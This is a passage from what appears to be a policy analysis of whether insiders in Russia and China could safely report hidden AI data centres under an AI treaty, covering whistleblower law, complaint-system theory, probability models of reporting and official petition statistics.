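She can also leave her name off the letter. The office will not answer a letter that lacks a surname or an address, but if the letter describes an unlawful act and the person responsible, the office must pass it to the competent state body. Read literally, the rule requires both, so a letter that gives the location of the building but names nobody might go no further. The engineer could easily meet this condition, since she knows who gave her the access card. But she would never hear what happened, and if her manager dismissed her a month later, she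 would struggle to show that she had reported anything.

### Reports of crime and the prosecutor's office

An anonymous report of a crime is weaker still. Myers, Stephenson and Pominov explain in *Protection of whistleblowers in CoE member states* (2014), written for the Council of Europe, that Article 141 of the Code of Criminal Procedure does not allow investigators to open a criminal case based on an anonymous statement. If the information needs an immediate check, investigators should pass it to a body that can carry one out. Myers and colleagues conclude that anonymous reports of corruption are effectively useless. This may go slightly too far, because if the police check the tip and find the chips, that evidence could presumably support a case.

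Whether a report is signed matters because the strongest protection is for people involved in a criminal case. Shvets and colleagues note that the state can guard people endangered by their part in criminal proceedings over corruption, relocate them or even give them new identities. A person who has only sent a letter does not qualify. She has to sign her report first, and investigators then decide whether there is a case in which she could be a witness.

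A treaty violation may well involve no corruption. The corruption crimes that Myers and colleagues list include bribery of officials, bribery inside companies, embezzlement, money laundering and the misuse of budget funds, but not a false treaty declaration. To report corruption, a person would need to know of a bribe or stolen money as well as a building full of chips.

The prosecutor's office is the other obvious place to send a report. Russian prosecutors bring criminal cases to court, but they also supervise whether state bodies and companies obey the law, so a letter about a city that helped to hide a site falls within their work. An internal order from 2013 covers how they handle such letters. If the law on appeals applies to her letter, she can demand that they register it, answer it on the merits and tell her if they send it elsewhere, and she can challenge the answer. She cannot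 use that law to demand an inspection, a particular order to the company or a prosecution. A reply that the prosecutor has found no grounds to act counts as an answer, and to challenge it she would have to show a court what was wrong with it.

Russians whose complaints failed at home could once take some cases to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is part of the Council of Europe. Russia has since left the council. Artemenko, Dolotov and colleagues (2023), in a report for HSE University in Moscow, *Развитие антикоррупционного законодательства и комплаенса в новых условиях*, expect that leaving will not affect how well Russian anti-corruption law works. But people whose complaints fail today have lost the only outside court that could have ruled against the Russian government.

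### Officials who must report attempts to corrupt them

Article 9 of Russia's anti-corruption law (273-FZ, 2008) requires officials to tell their employer, the prosecutor's office or another state body when somebody tries to draw them into corruption. The HSE University Anti-Corruption Portal's *Russia Expands the List of Individuals Obliged to Report Their Incitement* lists who has such a duty: state and municipal servants, central bank staff, people in state corporations, certain employees of organisations that serve federal bodies, and members of regional parliaments. In December 2022 an amendment added people who hold public office in the regions and gave them five days to report.

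A private engineer is not on the list. Her counterpart in the ministry that receives AI declarations would be, but only if the company offered him money to overlook the fourth site, in which case he would have to report the offer. If he noticed that the site was missing from the declaration, he would have no such duty. Nor would he have to report a colleague who took the money, although the law does count a report of another official's corruption as a ground for state protection. The HSE University Anti-Corruption Portal notes that Russian law has no special procedure for officials who learn of somebody else's corruption, so they have to write to the authorities like any other citizen.

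An official who reports gets the state's protection, but until investigators open a criminal case and he takes part in it, he can count on only one safeguard: for a year after he reports, his superiors may not discipline him without the consent of a commission on official conduct. This rule comes from a 2013 presidential decree and was meant as a stopgap pending proper legislation.

His name may also go into a register. In May 2026 Vedomosti reported, in *Минюст хочет усилить систему внутреннего контроля коррупции*, that the justice ministry had drafted a journal for recording attempts to corrupt its staff. Each entry would include the name of the employee who reported the attempt and what the ministry decided. Keeping this record is reasonable, since an official who has complied with his duty may want proof of it, but it also gives anyone with access to the journal a list of the people who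 report. The Russian news service NSN ran the story under a headline about writing down employees who were "inclined to corruption". That is an easy mistake to make about such a list, and it would not encourage officials to report.

### The whistleblower bill

Russia came fairly close to a better law. In 2013 the labour ministry recognised that people who report corruption needed protection, and in his anti-corruption plan for 2014 and 2015 the president told the government to prepare a law. The ministry published a draft of a separate law in 2015, but very little happened for the next two years. A second draft, an addition to the existing anti-corruption law, was ready by February 2017. According to *The Ministry of Labour and Social Protection of the Russian Federation* (2017), a notice on the procurement website of the Tatarstan region, this draft covered illegal activities in private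 enterprises as well as state bodies. In October 2017 the government sent a bill to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament.

The bill would have kept confidential the identity of the person who reported and the content of the report, unless she agreed to disclosure. A lawyer would have helped her for free, both to write the report and to fight any discrimination that followed. For two years, her employer could have dismissed, transferred or disciplined her only after an ethics commission or similar body had considered the matter at a meeting to which the employer had to invite a prosecutor.

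These terms were better than those in the 2013 decree, but the employer kept a good deal of control. As Shvets and colleagues describe the text, he could dismiss her within the two years if his own internal investigation found her report unfounded. The Anti-Corruption Portal's *Proposals have been prepared in Russia to legislate mechanisms for protection* found another gap. At least a quarter of an official ethics commission's members must come from outside the organisation, but the bill set no such condition for the "similar body" that would do the same job elsewhere, so a company could perhaps have filled it with its own managers. The portal also doubted that lawyers provided to her for free would stay loyal if the people she had accused offered them money.

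The Duma passed the bill at its first reading, and the committee on security and corruption then prepared amendments. According to Life.ru's *Госдума подготовила поправки к законопроекту о защите сообщивших о коррупции*, which cites the newspaper Izvestia, an employee who reported corruption could have lost her job only if she wished to leave or a special commission decided to dismiss her, and she could have challenged the commission's decision. For two years, her employer could not have demoted her.

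Russia adopted neither the 2015 draft nor the 2017 bill, according to the HSE University Anti-Corruption Portal. In 2023 Artemenko and colleagues were still listing the protection of people who report corruption as an important task, yet they also held that Russian anti-corruption legislation fully meets international standards. Nine years earlier, Myers and colleagues had found "no convincing system of whistleblower protection" in the country. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the international standard is low. Article 33 of the UN Convention against Corruption obliges states only to consider protecting people who report, and Russia has considered it.

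The bill would have helped the engineer only if she had reported corruption. To report an undeclared cluster where no bribe was involved, she would have had to rely on ordinary employment law, as she does now. That law gives her some protection. Shvets and colleagues explain that Russian law prohibits discrimination at work and lists every ground on which an employer may dismiss an employee for cause, and that reporting possible corruption is not one of them. The same reasoning should hold for reporting a hidden site. But a company that wanted to dismiss her would look for a ground that is on the list, and it might find one in her handling of confidential network plans.

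### Rewards and false reports

The 2015 draft would also have allowed the state to reward people who reported corruption, but the later bill seems to have dropped the idea. Myers and colleagues, who discussed rewards while Russia was still considering them, raised an objection that also applies to an AI treaty. Most schemes tie the payment to the size of the fraud or the sum the state recovers. Under the American False Claims Act, for instance, a person who sues on the government's behalf typically receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money. Nobody gets paid for an early warning, and in theory a person can earn more by waiting while the damage grows. The Chinese securities scheme, which pays a percentage of fines, has the same fault. For a hidden training run, the delay would be worse than the cost, because the treaty is meant to stop the model before it is finished. A fixed sum for the first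 confirmed report of an undeclared site would avoid the problem.

Under the law on appeals, a court can make a citizen who knowingly gave false information repay what the office spent on checking it. The 2017 bill added no new penalty for false reports of corruption and left prosecution to existing law. In both cases the person must have known that the information was false, so the engineer should be safe if she honestly mistakes a backup site for a secret one. It is less certain that officials would accept that she was honest. They could also charge her with something else, as happened to the tax adviser Sergei Magnitsky after he accused police officers of taking part in a fraud.

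### The end of annual income declarations

If the safest way to report a hidden site is to report the official who helped hide it, the engineer needs evidence connecting that official to the company. The official's income declaration could once have provided it. Rules dating from 2008 required Russian civil servants to publish what they and their close relatives earned and owned. Anyone could have noticed, for example, that the head of the city's land department had acquired a second house the same year the company acquired its plot.

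On 18 December 2025 the State Duma voted to end the annual declarations. The Moscow Times' *State Duma Votes to End Annual Financial Disclosures for Officials* reported that a closed state system called Poseidon would track officials' income and property in real time, using data from the tax service and the financial monitoring agency. The change took effect at the start of 2026. Officials must still file a declaration when they take up a post, move between agencies or buy something worth more than their family earned in the previous three years.

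The chairman of the Duma's security committee, Vasily Piskaryov, argued that yearly checks reveal corrupt schemes only months later. This is a fair point, since an investigator with access to Poseidon may well see a suspicious purchase sooner than under the old rules. But only authorised bodies, such as the Presidential Administration and the Federal Protective Service, have direct access. The engineer does not have it, and the prosecutor who reads her letter may have to ask someone else to search the system.

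Most of the harm to her came before the 2025 vote. In December 2022, President Putin suspended the publication of declarations for as long as the war in Ukraine lasts, and older ones soon began to disappear from official websites, as The Moscow Times also reported. The 2025 vote removed the prospect of getting them back. Even if publication resumed after the war, she would have no yearly record to compare with the house.

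### How a treaty could use the appeals law

Drafters of an AI treaty could use Article 3 of the law on appeals (59-FZ), which lists Russia's international treaties among the rules that govern how offices handle appeals. Myers and colleagues add that, under Article 15 of the Constitution, international norms take priority over domestic ones. A treaty could therefore specify which Russian office receives reports about undeclared computing, how quickly it must act and when it must inform the treaty body. The Russian government would probably insist on a narrow reading. Artemenko and colleagues write that Russia applies the UN corruption convention in strict accordance with its own Constitution and with regard to the particular features of its legal system.

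Without such a clause, the law on appeals does not oblige an office to tell the treaty body anything. But unlike the Chinese discipline rules, it does not require the engineer to keep the answer to herself. If the matter affects an indefinite number of people, the office may also publish its answer on its website, where the treaty body could read it, so long as the office does not reveal what was in her letter.

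Secrecy law limits both possibilities. If answering would reveal a state secret or another secret protected by federal law, the office tells the citizen only that it cannot answer. That reply could mean that the fourth site is a state project or that the company has claimed a trade secret, and the engineer would have no way to tell which. By then the office would have her name, address and account of what she saw.

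## Theories of why such states invite complaints and whom they protect

China and Russia both require offices at every level of government to take complaints from the public, though neither country has a reputation for welcoming criticism. Researchers offer two main accounts of why, and of what happens to the complaints. In the first, rulers need honest complaints because they can't otherwise find out what their distant subordinates are doing. In the second, the office that receives a complaint shares superiors or interests with the person accused, and the two cover for each other. Both accounts can be true of one country, or even of one office. The difference matters to an engineer reporting a hidden data centre, because an office that rulers rely on for information has a reason to protect her, while one that shares interests with the accused may reveal her name.

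### Complaints as information for rulers

The first account comes from a study of the United States Congress, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984), which compared two ways for legislators to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators look for misconduct themselves. With a "fire alarm", they give citizens and interest groups a way to complain, and investigate an agency only when someone does. Fire alarms take legislators less effort because the people harmed by misconduct watch for it. A legislature that seems to neglect its agencies may therefore be supervising them quite well.

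Rulers without a free press or competitive elections need such alarms even more. Heurlin (2016), in *Protest and Policy Outcomes under Authoritarianism*, describes broad agreement among scholars that dictators are short of information. In China, several levels of officials stand between the leaders and the public, and each has a reason to send good news upwards, so petitions give the leaders another source of information. One study Heurlin cites found that provincial officials were more likely to inflate growth figures when a change of leadership created chances for promotion.

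The political scientist Martin Dimitrov has developed this idea for communist states. His *What the Party Wanted to Know* treats citizens' complaints in communist Bulgaria as a measure of public opinion. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, he said that single-party communist regimes outlast every other type of dictatorship, and argued that they have found ways to ease their shortage of information. One is to let citizens volunteer it, mostly by complaining. The American Academy in Berlin summarises his later book as arguing that any autocracy can easily collect information from people against their will, but only some can get people to offer it. If that is right, a ruler has a selfish reason to protect the engineer, because punishing her would discourage other engineers from reporting.

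The theory fits the Soviet Union better than present-day Russia, which is no longer a single-party state. Russia kept the Soviet categories of appeal in its 2006 law but may not depend on the letters in the same way.

Even in China, the information that leaders get from petitions is mostly about discontent. Heurlin reports that petition offices received 10 to 13 million petitions a year throughout the 2000s, so the offices have to decide which ones matter. They look at how many people complain, how disruptive the complainants are and whether they take the matter to Beijing. One complaint suggests that a local official is incompetent, but thousands of similar complaints suggest that a policy is wrong, and the subject becomes a "burning issue" on which top leaders receive reports. A hidden data centre is unlikely to produce thousands of complaints, and may produce only one, from somebody who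 would rather not attract attention.

The promotion system doesn't help her much either. Heurlin explains that the Communist Party's top leaders control the careers of ministers and provincial chiefs, and that since the 1990s they have cared most about social stability and economic growth. That gave provinces a reason to answer farmers who protested about their land. A data centre adds to growth and upsets nobody, so a mayor who ignores the engineer's letter risks little unless the central government also starts judging mayors on treaty compliance. She might do better with a ministry. Ministers have narrower tasks than provincial chiefs, and Heurlin finds that they usually favour more generous responses to complaints. A ministry held accountable for the accuracy of AI declarations would have an unusually strong reason to read her letter.

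Rulers can also use the information without helping the person who supplied it. Zhang (2009), in *Why the Chinese Public Prefer Administrative Petitioning over Litigation*, concludes that petitioning very rarely solves the petitioner's problem and is much less effective than going to court. Minzner, in *What Has Happened to Petitioning in China Since the 2005 Xinfang Regulations?*, writes that the authorities report overwhelming success, but the channels rarely provide redress and are linked to a wide range of abuses of petitioners. In this darker version of the first account, petitioning is a tool of control. Leaders learn from petitions where there is trouble, then choose whether to respond with money, a change of policy or the police.

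In a case Zhang recounts, they chose more than one. In 1998 and 1999 people in Ningxiang, a county in Hunan province, demonstrated against local fees. The second demonstration ended in a clash with local government forces in which one peasant died. The protesters then petitioned the provincial capital and several offices in Beijing, and newspapers took up the story. The dead man's family received 60,000 yuan, nine organisers of the rallies went to prison for two to six years, and the authorities did nothing about the fees. The organisers seem to have been punished more for the rallies than for the petitions, so someone who only writes a letter is probably in less danger. Even so, getting the information to Beijing did not protect the organisers.

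### Collusion between the office and the accused

The second account comes from the French economist Jean Tirole, who in 1986 published a model with an owner, a worker and a supervisor whom the owner pays to watch the worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker would like to hide. He can't forge proof, but he can suppress it, and the worker will pay him to do so. The owner can't see this bargain, so she can prevent it only by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to suppress it.

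In the engineer's case, the owner is the central government, the supervisor is the city office that opens her letter, and the worker is her company. Suppose the company would lose 50 million yuan if the fourth site closed. Unless the official who receives the letter would gain something comparable by passing it on, he and the company could both benefit from a deal to bury it. His reward need not be cash. It could be a job for a nephew or the goodwill of a mayor who likes the company. China's rewards for tips go to the person who reports, but Tirole's remedy would reward the official who acts on the report. The government can also threaten to punish officials who bury reports, as the petition regulations do, but this works only if someone higher up is likely to find out.

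Tirole's model has no separate informant, and adding one makes the problem worse. If the proof comes from the engineer, the office can offer to tell the company who she is, as well as offering to keep quiet about the proof.

The engineer could send copies of her letter to several offices, so that the company would have to win over all of them. Suppose each office has a 60 per cent chance of colluding, independently of the others, and that any office that colludes also gives the company her name. Sending three letters instead of one raises her chance of reaching at least one honest office from 40 to 78 per cent, but it also raises the chance that the company learns her name from 60 to 94 per cent. Extra copies therefore help the treaty but put her at greater risk, unless she can leave her name off.

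### What both accounts predict

Both accounts predict that the state will tolerate complaints about local officials and that complaints about the centre will be dangerous. If rulers want information, they can learn something new from a letter about a city's misconduct, but a letter about a cluster they ordered themselves reveals only who is willing to talk about it. If offices collude, a provincial discipline body can safely investigate a mayor, who has little power over it. Every office in both countries is subject to the central leadership, so whoever receives a complaint about the centre depends on the accused.

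Evidence of this pattern therefore can't settle which account is right. The accounts differ more over how a complaint about a city is handled when it arrives at the city's own office. A ruler who wanted honest information would keep such letters away from the city, while an office that colludes would welcome them. Chinese rules partly fit both accounts. Under the discipline bodies' rules, staff must send a misdirected letter up without copying it, but the petition regulations send problems back to where they arose. Judged by their rules alone, the discipline bodies look more like a fire alarm. Finding out how officials actually behave requires evidence, including experiments on how they respond to complaints.

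Neither account gives a government any reason to tell the treaty body. The ruler in the first account wants the truth for his own use.

### The case against domestic channels

Someone who thinks that an AI treaty should not rely on domestic channels at all could argue from four premises:

1. The office that receives the report answers to the host state.
2. The office learns who made the report.
3. The host state gains by keeping the report quiet.
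4. Nobody outside the country sees whether the reporter suffers for it.

When the state directs the violation, the ministry that hid the site controls the office that receives complaints, can trace a letter to its sender, wants silence, and can present any punishment as an ordinary secrecy case. Under these four conditions, the channel helps the state find insiders who report violations and does nothing for the other treaty members.

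For an unauthorised violation, the first premise is true but proves less. The office still answers to the host state, but that state includes both a central government that the company has deceived and a city that helped deceive it. The outcome depends on which of them has more influence over the office, so a provincial discipline body is a better place to send the letter than the city's own petition office.

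The second premise holds for any signed report, whoever is behind the site. Both countries also accept some unsigned letters, but the contents may still identify the author. The danger depends on whether a company or a ministry is behind the site, because a company has to guess who wrote the report or find a contact in the office that received it, while a ministry can ask for the file.

The third premise is only partly true here. A central government that the company deceived has reason to close the site, but it may still gain by not telling the treaty body. Suppose that admitting a breach would do the government 10 units of harm through embarrassment and sanctions, and that a concealed breach would do 50 if other members discovered it. The government should admit the breach only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. Better satellites and chip tracking would therefore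 make domestic channels more useful, because they would make concealment riskier. A treaty that treated voluntary admissions leniently would also make these channels more useful.

The fourth premise is mostly true in both cases. Ningxiang reached the newspapers because thousands of people took part, but the dismissal of one engineer looks from abroad like any other dismissal. If the violation was unauthorised, the central government can at least see the retaliation and punish the company if it wants to. The engineer's colleagues will probably see it too. Heurlin describes research on how local governments deterred later protests by repressing protesting workers, partly through the stories people told about the repression. Retaliation that frightens insiders but is invisible to inspectors is especially harmful to a treaty, because reports stop and nobody outside knows why.

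When the state has not authorised a violation, the argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that a report made through this channel will reach the treaty body, but much weaker reason to expect the site to stay open.

### When reporting is worth the risk

The engineer's earlier test for reporting at home assumed that her report would succeed whenever the violation was unauthorised. A more realistic test has four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that her report leads to action and *b* the value she places on that action. Let *q* now stand for the chance that somebody punishes her for reporting, and *c* for what the punishment would cost her. If she weighs only these things, she should report when

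*p·b* > *q·c*.

Suppose she is certain that the violation is unauthorised, and thinks a signed report has a 40 per cent chance of leading to action and a 20 per cent chance of bringing punishment. She should report if she values action more than half as much as avoiding punishment. An anonymous letter might have only a 15 per cent chance of leading to action and a 5 per cent chance of bringing punishment, so it would be worth sending if she valued action more than a third as much as avoiding punishment. Anonymity can therefore make a report worthwhile even though it makes success less likely.

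Suppose she is only 80 per cent sure that the site is not a state project. If it is one, a signed report has no chance of leading to action and a 90 per cent chance of leading to punishment. Her overall *p* therefore falls to 32 per cent and her *q* rises to 34 per cent, so she must value action slightly more than she fears punishment. This modest doubt doubles the value she must place on action. A reward raises *b* but does not reduce the doubt.

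Her decision also depends on her colleagues. If she expects one of them to report, her own letter adds less, so she may leave it to them. But she may also feel safer if others report too, and officials may believe two engineers more readily than one. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender who may abuse several people, each of whom decides whether to report. When the punishment is large relative to what the offender gains from the crime, each victim is more willing to report if she expects others to do so. Their reports can then become almost worthless as evidence, and crime is common. One remedy is to reduce the punishment, which is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty with severe penalties.

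The result doesn't carry over completely, because it depends partly on an offender who chooses his victims, so that one victim's experience makes it less likely that he abused another. The engineers, by contrast, have all seen the same building. The reluctance to go first does carry over. A later paper, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), adds a risk of retaliation and finds a similar collapse when a court pools accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one unspecified offence and conviction brings severe punishment. This suggests that the treaty body should judge each alleged site separately instead of adding up vague suspicions about a country.

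### Why acting on every report exposes the reporter

Even an honest office can silence insiders if it acts on every report and leaves everyone else alone. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) shows why, using a model in which a principal decides whether to intervene against an agent based on messages from a monitor who knows what the agent has done. The principal can't verify the messages, and the agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

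If inspectors come only after a report, the company learns from their arrival that somebody has talked. It can therefore warn the people who know about the site that they will suffer if inspectors appear. If the warning keeps everyone quiet, no inspectors come and the company never has to punish anyone. The principal sees no reports and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

Inspecting some unreported sites makes a visit weaker evidence of a report. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody has reported its site. If inspectors visit every reported site and no others, a visit proves that there was a report. If they also visit 20 per cent of unreported sites, the chance that a visited site was reported falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 per cent. The company's threat to punish engineers after a visit also becomes harder to sustain, because it must sometimes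 punish engineers who kept quiet or admit that it was bluffing. Dismissing the network team after every routine visit would disrupt the company's model training.

The principal can also ignore some reports. If inspectors acted on only half the reports in this example, the figure would fall further, to about 22 per cent. But a training run may last only a few months, so ignoring half of the valid reports would let many prohibited runs finish. Adding inspections is the better way to provide cover, if the treaty's budget allows.

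A hidden site makes this harder, because inspectors can't pick it at random from a list of declared sites. Routine visits to the company's three declared data centres would give the engineer no cover when inspectors turned up at the undeclared fourth. They would need to draw from a wider list that included it, such as all buildings that use a lot of electricity, and would then spend many visits on other kinds of sites, such as aluminium smelters. This cover would also only make it harder for the company to guess who complained, and wouldn't protect her if the office colluded with the company and told it who wrote.

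### What silence proves

If the treaty body has received no reports from a country, this may be evidence that the country is complying. The strength of that evidence depends on the forwarding rate, which is the probability that a domestic channel passes a valid report on to the treaty body.

In the opening example, with 200 insiders and an independent 1 per cent chance for each, the probability of at least one report is 86.6 per cent; call this *r*. Let *f* be the forwarding rate and π the probability of a violation that the treaty body assumed beforehand. If nobody makes false reports, and the office makes one decision for all the letters about a site, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a violation after silence is

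π(1 − *rf*) / (1 − π*rf*).

If the prior probability of a violation is 20 per cent and the authorities forward 90 per cent of complaints, silence lowers that probability to about 5 per cent. If they forward only 10 per cent, silence lowers it to about 19 per cent, so the treaty body learns almost nothing, even though the same number of engineers wrote letters.

The treaty body would also need to know the number of insiders. If only 20 people know about the site, even a forwarding rate of 0.9 leaves the probability of a report reaching the treaty body at about 17 per cent. A government can therefore make silence uninformative by keeping a project small, without interfering with the complaint offices.

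Whether insiders decide independently matters nearly as much. Suppose half the time a strict security department leaves nobody willing to report, and the rest of the time each of the 200 insiders has a 2 per cent chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one report falls from 87 to 49 per cent. With a forwarding rate of 0.9, the probability of a violation given silence rises from 5 to 12 per cent. Marquis, in *Martin Dimitrov on ‘Dictatorship and Information’*, takes the continuing fall in Chinese petitioning as a sign that the government has become less responsive. Other explanations are possible, but a treaty body should be wary of treating a fall in reports as good news.

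A single forwarding rate also hides the difference between unauthorised and state-directed violations. Suppose the 20 per cent prior consists of 10 per cent for each, and the government forwards nine in ten reports of unauthorised violations and none of state-directed ones. Silence then lowers the probability of an unauthorised violation to about 2 per cent but slightly raises that of a state-directed one, to about 11 per cent.

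## Official statistics and surveys of people who complained

China publishes figures that seem to show how likely the authorities are to act on the engineer's report, and its critics cite a survey that seems to show how likely she is to be punished. Both are easy to misread, mostly because of who and what they count.

### Reports, cases and punishments in China

The discipline and supervision bodies publish running totals during the year. The figures for the first nine months of 2026 come from Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官方公布1-9月纪检监察机关立案省部级及以上干部73人* (2026), and the punishment figures come from *1至9月全国纪检监察机关立案省部级及以上干部73人* (宋, 2026). Central News Agency's *中國前3季90省部級高幹遭立案調查 比2024全年還多* (2025) and China Times' *陸紀檢監察機關今年前9月已處分41.4萬人 含22名省部級幹部* (2021) cover the same months of 2025 and 2021.

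| January to September | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, calls, visits and online messages received | 2,842,000 | 3,144,000 | 3,506,000 |
| Accusations among them | – | 996,000 | 847,000 |
| Leads handled | 1,364,000 | 1,976,000 | 2,149,000 |
| Cases opened | 470,000 | 789,000 | 800,000 |
| People punished | 414,000 | 677,000 | 680,000 |

The first row is a count of messages, so a person who writes three times adds three to the total. In 2026 only about a quarter of the messages contained an accusation. The rest presumably include appeals, suggestions and letters meant for another office.

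The totals do not show what share of accusations succeeded, because they do not connect any punishment to any accusation. The number of people punished was 80 per cent of the number of accusations, but the offices handled two and a half times as many leads as accusations. Unless one accusation often produces several leads, most leads must have come from elsewhere, such as inspections, audits and other agencies. Even if each accusation named a different person, the share that succeeded could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent, a range too wide to help the engineer much.

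The number of cases seems to depend little on the number of letters. Between 2025 and 2026 accusations fell by 15 per cent while cases rose slightly. Since 2021 cases have risen by 70 per cent and incoming messages by only 23 per cent. The leadership's eagerness to punish people probably explains more of the increase in cases than public willingness to report them does.

Accusations could have fallen because there is less wrongdoing, because people trust the offices less, or because the offices now treat persistent complainants differently. In the discipline commission's report on 2025, its head, Li Xi, called for further work to curb repeat reports and for severe punishment of false accusations.

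Most of those punished held no high position. By 宋's count, 467,000 of the 680,000 were in a category below ordinary officials, which covers people in villages, companies and elsewhere. Only 3,680 held bureau rank, roughly that of the mayor of a large city, and 105 ranked higher. There are far fewer mayors than village cadres, so these figures do not show that mayors are safer from investigation. They also do not show how many company managers the offices punished, because the category groups them with villagers.

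The offices also took about 1.39 million separate measures against people in those nine months. Half were of the mildest kind, which Central News Agency describes as routine criticism, interviews and written inquiries. No one publishes how often officials work out from an interview or inquiry who complained about them.

In 2025 the system opened cases against 4,119 of its own staff and detained 313, according to Li's report. These figures bear on whether the engineer can trust the office, but they could be evidence either that the offices employ corrupt people or that they catch them. The report also describes moving deputy heads of city and county commissions to posts in other places, partly because supervision is difficult where everybody knows everybody, which suggests that the commission itself takes local collusion seriously.

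The number of people punished rose from 889,000 in 2024 to 983,000 in 2025, according to Newsgd's *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*. None of these totals counts people who suffered for reporting, so they cannot show how common retaliation was.

Some cases begin with a dishonest tip. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's draft work report (2026) describes investigators who forged a tip so that they could open a case against people at a company in another province. They froze or seized more than 100 million yuan before prosecutors intervened. In another case, a businessman had evidence fabricated and made a false report, and investigators friendly to him arrested 12 people from a company elsewhere. Both cases would have looked like the result of a successful report until prosecutors undid them.

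### What counts as a resolved petition

Petition offices deal with far more people and have even higher success rates. Most petitions do not concern corruption. An official survey from the mid-2000s, cited by the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch, found that only 13 per cent of complaints did, while the largest group, 40 per cent, concerned police, courts and prosecutors.

In 2005 the Ministry of Public Security told local police to deal with petitioners' complaints, and a month later it reported that police had resolved 71.7 per cent of them. Human Rights Watch called this "not a credible assertion", because a complaint can be "resolved" without anyone accepting that it was right. The objection seems fair, but it rests on the meaning of "resolved", and nobody outside the ministry appears to have checked a sample of the cases.

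More recent figures from Beijing Dongcheng District Petition Office measure punctuality. Its *2025年法治政府建设年度情况报告* reports that the office accepted 100 per cent of petitions in time and finished 100 per cent by the deadline. An office that rejected every petition within 60 days could report the same figures. The office also reports resolving 41 difficult long-standing cases during the year, which is closer to what a petitioner cares about, but it does not give the number of such cases that remain open.

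The procuratorate's report describes one resolved case. A villager paralysed in a traffic accident in 1995 sued for damages in 2022. The court rejected his claim because more than 20 years had passed, and he asked the procuratorate to intervene. Prosecutors found nothing wrong with the court's decision, but a senior official visited him and arranged financial help, and he then gave up his lawsuit and his petitions. The state counts the case as a success largely because he stopped asking, although he did not get what he had asked for. The outcome was probably humane, and he may well have been content with it. By the same standard, the state would count it as a success if an engineer stopped writing about the fourth site after the city found her a better job.

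The share of appeals that Russian prosecutors uphold also needs care, because it depends on how forwarded letters are counted. If prosecutors receive 100 letters, forward 40 to other bodies and uphold 12, they have upheld 12 per cent of the letters they received, or 20 per cent of those they decided. If the other bodies also count the 40, those letters enter the national total twice. An appeal about unpaid wages is also much easier to uphold than one about a hidden data centre, because the prosecutor only has to check a payslip. As in China, the share upheld does not measure what happened to the people who wrote.

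### Yu Jianrong's survey of petitioners

In 2004, Yu Jianrong, a professor at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, carried out the survey that critics cite most. Human Rights Watch reports that only three of the about 2,000 petitioners he surveyed (0.15 per cent) had had their problem resolved.

The answers about violence are at least as striking. Human Rights Watch's *Abuses Against Petitioners in Beijing* gives these figures:

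- Over 50 per cent said that an official had beaten them, and over 53 per cent that thugs hired by officials had.
- Over 40 per cent had relatives whom officials had beaten.
- Over 50 per cent had spent time in detention or prison.
- Nineteen per cent had served or received a sentence of re-education through labour, which the police could impose without a trial and which China has since abolished.

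The sample size behind these figures is not certain. Human Rights Watch's *Abuses against Petitioners at the Local Level* gives it as 632 when describing why people petitioned. Yu may have asked some questions of a smaller group, so "over half" could mean a little over 300 people or a little over 1,000, but in either case many people reported similar experiences.

Who those people were matters more. Yu surveyed petitioners who had carried their cases to Beijing. People whose county office solves their problem have no reason to make the journey, and those who succeed in Beijing go home, so the survey would have missed many successful petitioners. The figure of three in 2,000 shows that people who reach Beijing are very unlikely to get what they want there, but not how often a first letter to a local office works.

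Selection affects the violence figures too, but the direction is harder to determine. If officials beat one in ten of the people whose local complaints fail, and a beating makes a person ten times as likely to go to Beijing, there would be 100 petitioners in Beijing who had been beaten for every 90 who had not, or 53 per cent of the total. A true rate of 10 per cent would then produce roughly what Yu found.

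This assumption is plausible. When Yu asked why people had begun petitioning, 56.2 per cent gave the beating or arrest of petitioner activists as one reason, so for many in the sample, retaliation came before the journey and helped cause it.

Beatings also frighten people into giving up. If being beaten halved the chance that somebody went to Beijing, a finding that 50 per cent of petitioners there had been beaten would imply a true rate of 67 per cent among people whose local complaints had failed. People still in detention could not answer a questionnaire. Human Rights Watch similarly says that its own interviews were with the minority whom violence had not discouraged, while many others dropped their cases or never complained. The survey therefore shows that retaliation against persistent petitioners was common, but provides almost no evidence of the risk to an ordinary complainant.

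The petitioners also had little in common with the engineer. They complained mostly about corrupt cadres, land seizures, illegal fees and rigged village elections. They accused the officials who governed their villages, and did so in person, often for years, while she wants to send one letter, mainly about a company. But they usually had neighbours with the same grievance, which made them harder to single out than she would be.

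Farmers on the outskirts of Beijing told Human Rights Watch that they had signed a letter about a land seizure and the thugs who had attacked them, and had given it to someone in the government who was supposed to keep it confidential. They said he photocopied it and passed it to the official they had accused. When one of them confronted the deputy mayor, they said, he admitted that copies existed and then beat her badly enough to put her in hospital. Human Rights Watch could hardly have verified all of it. But this is the kind of leak that the engineer has most reason to fear, and a single clerk can cause it.

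### How counting petitioners encouraged interception

Some of the violence petitioners described happened in Beijing. Provincial and local governments posted staff there, mostly in plain clothes, whom petitioners called "retrievers" (*jiefang renyuan*). According to Human Rights Watch, they waited outside the national petition offices and listened for accents from their own province. Some offered money or promised to sort out the problem at home. A man from Liaoning said an official had offered him 50,000 yuan to stop, and that he refused because he wanted the police to admit they were wrong. Petitioners said the retrievers more often used force.

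Local officials went to this trouble because their superiors counted petitioners. Officials from regions that sent many people to Beijing faced criticism and suspension, and some provinces disciplined officials if even one person went. Bonuses also depended partly on how many petitions reached the national offices. Officials could lower these numbers by solving people's problems or by stopping them from travelling to Beijing. Stopping them was often easier, especially when the official had caused the problem.

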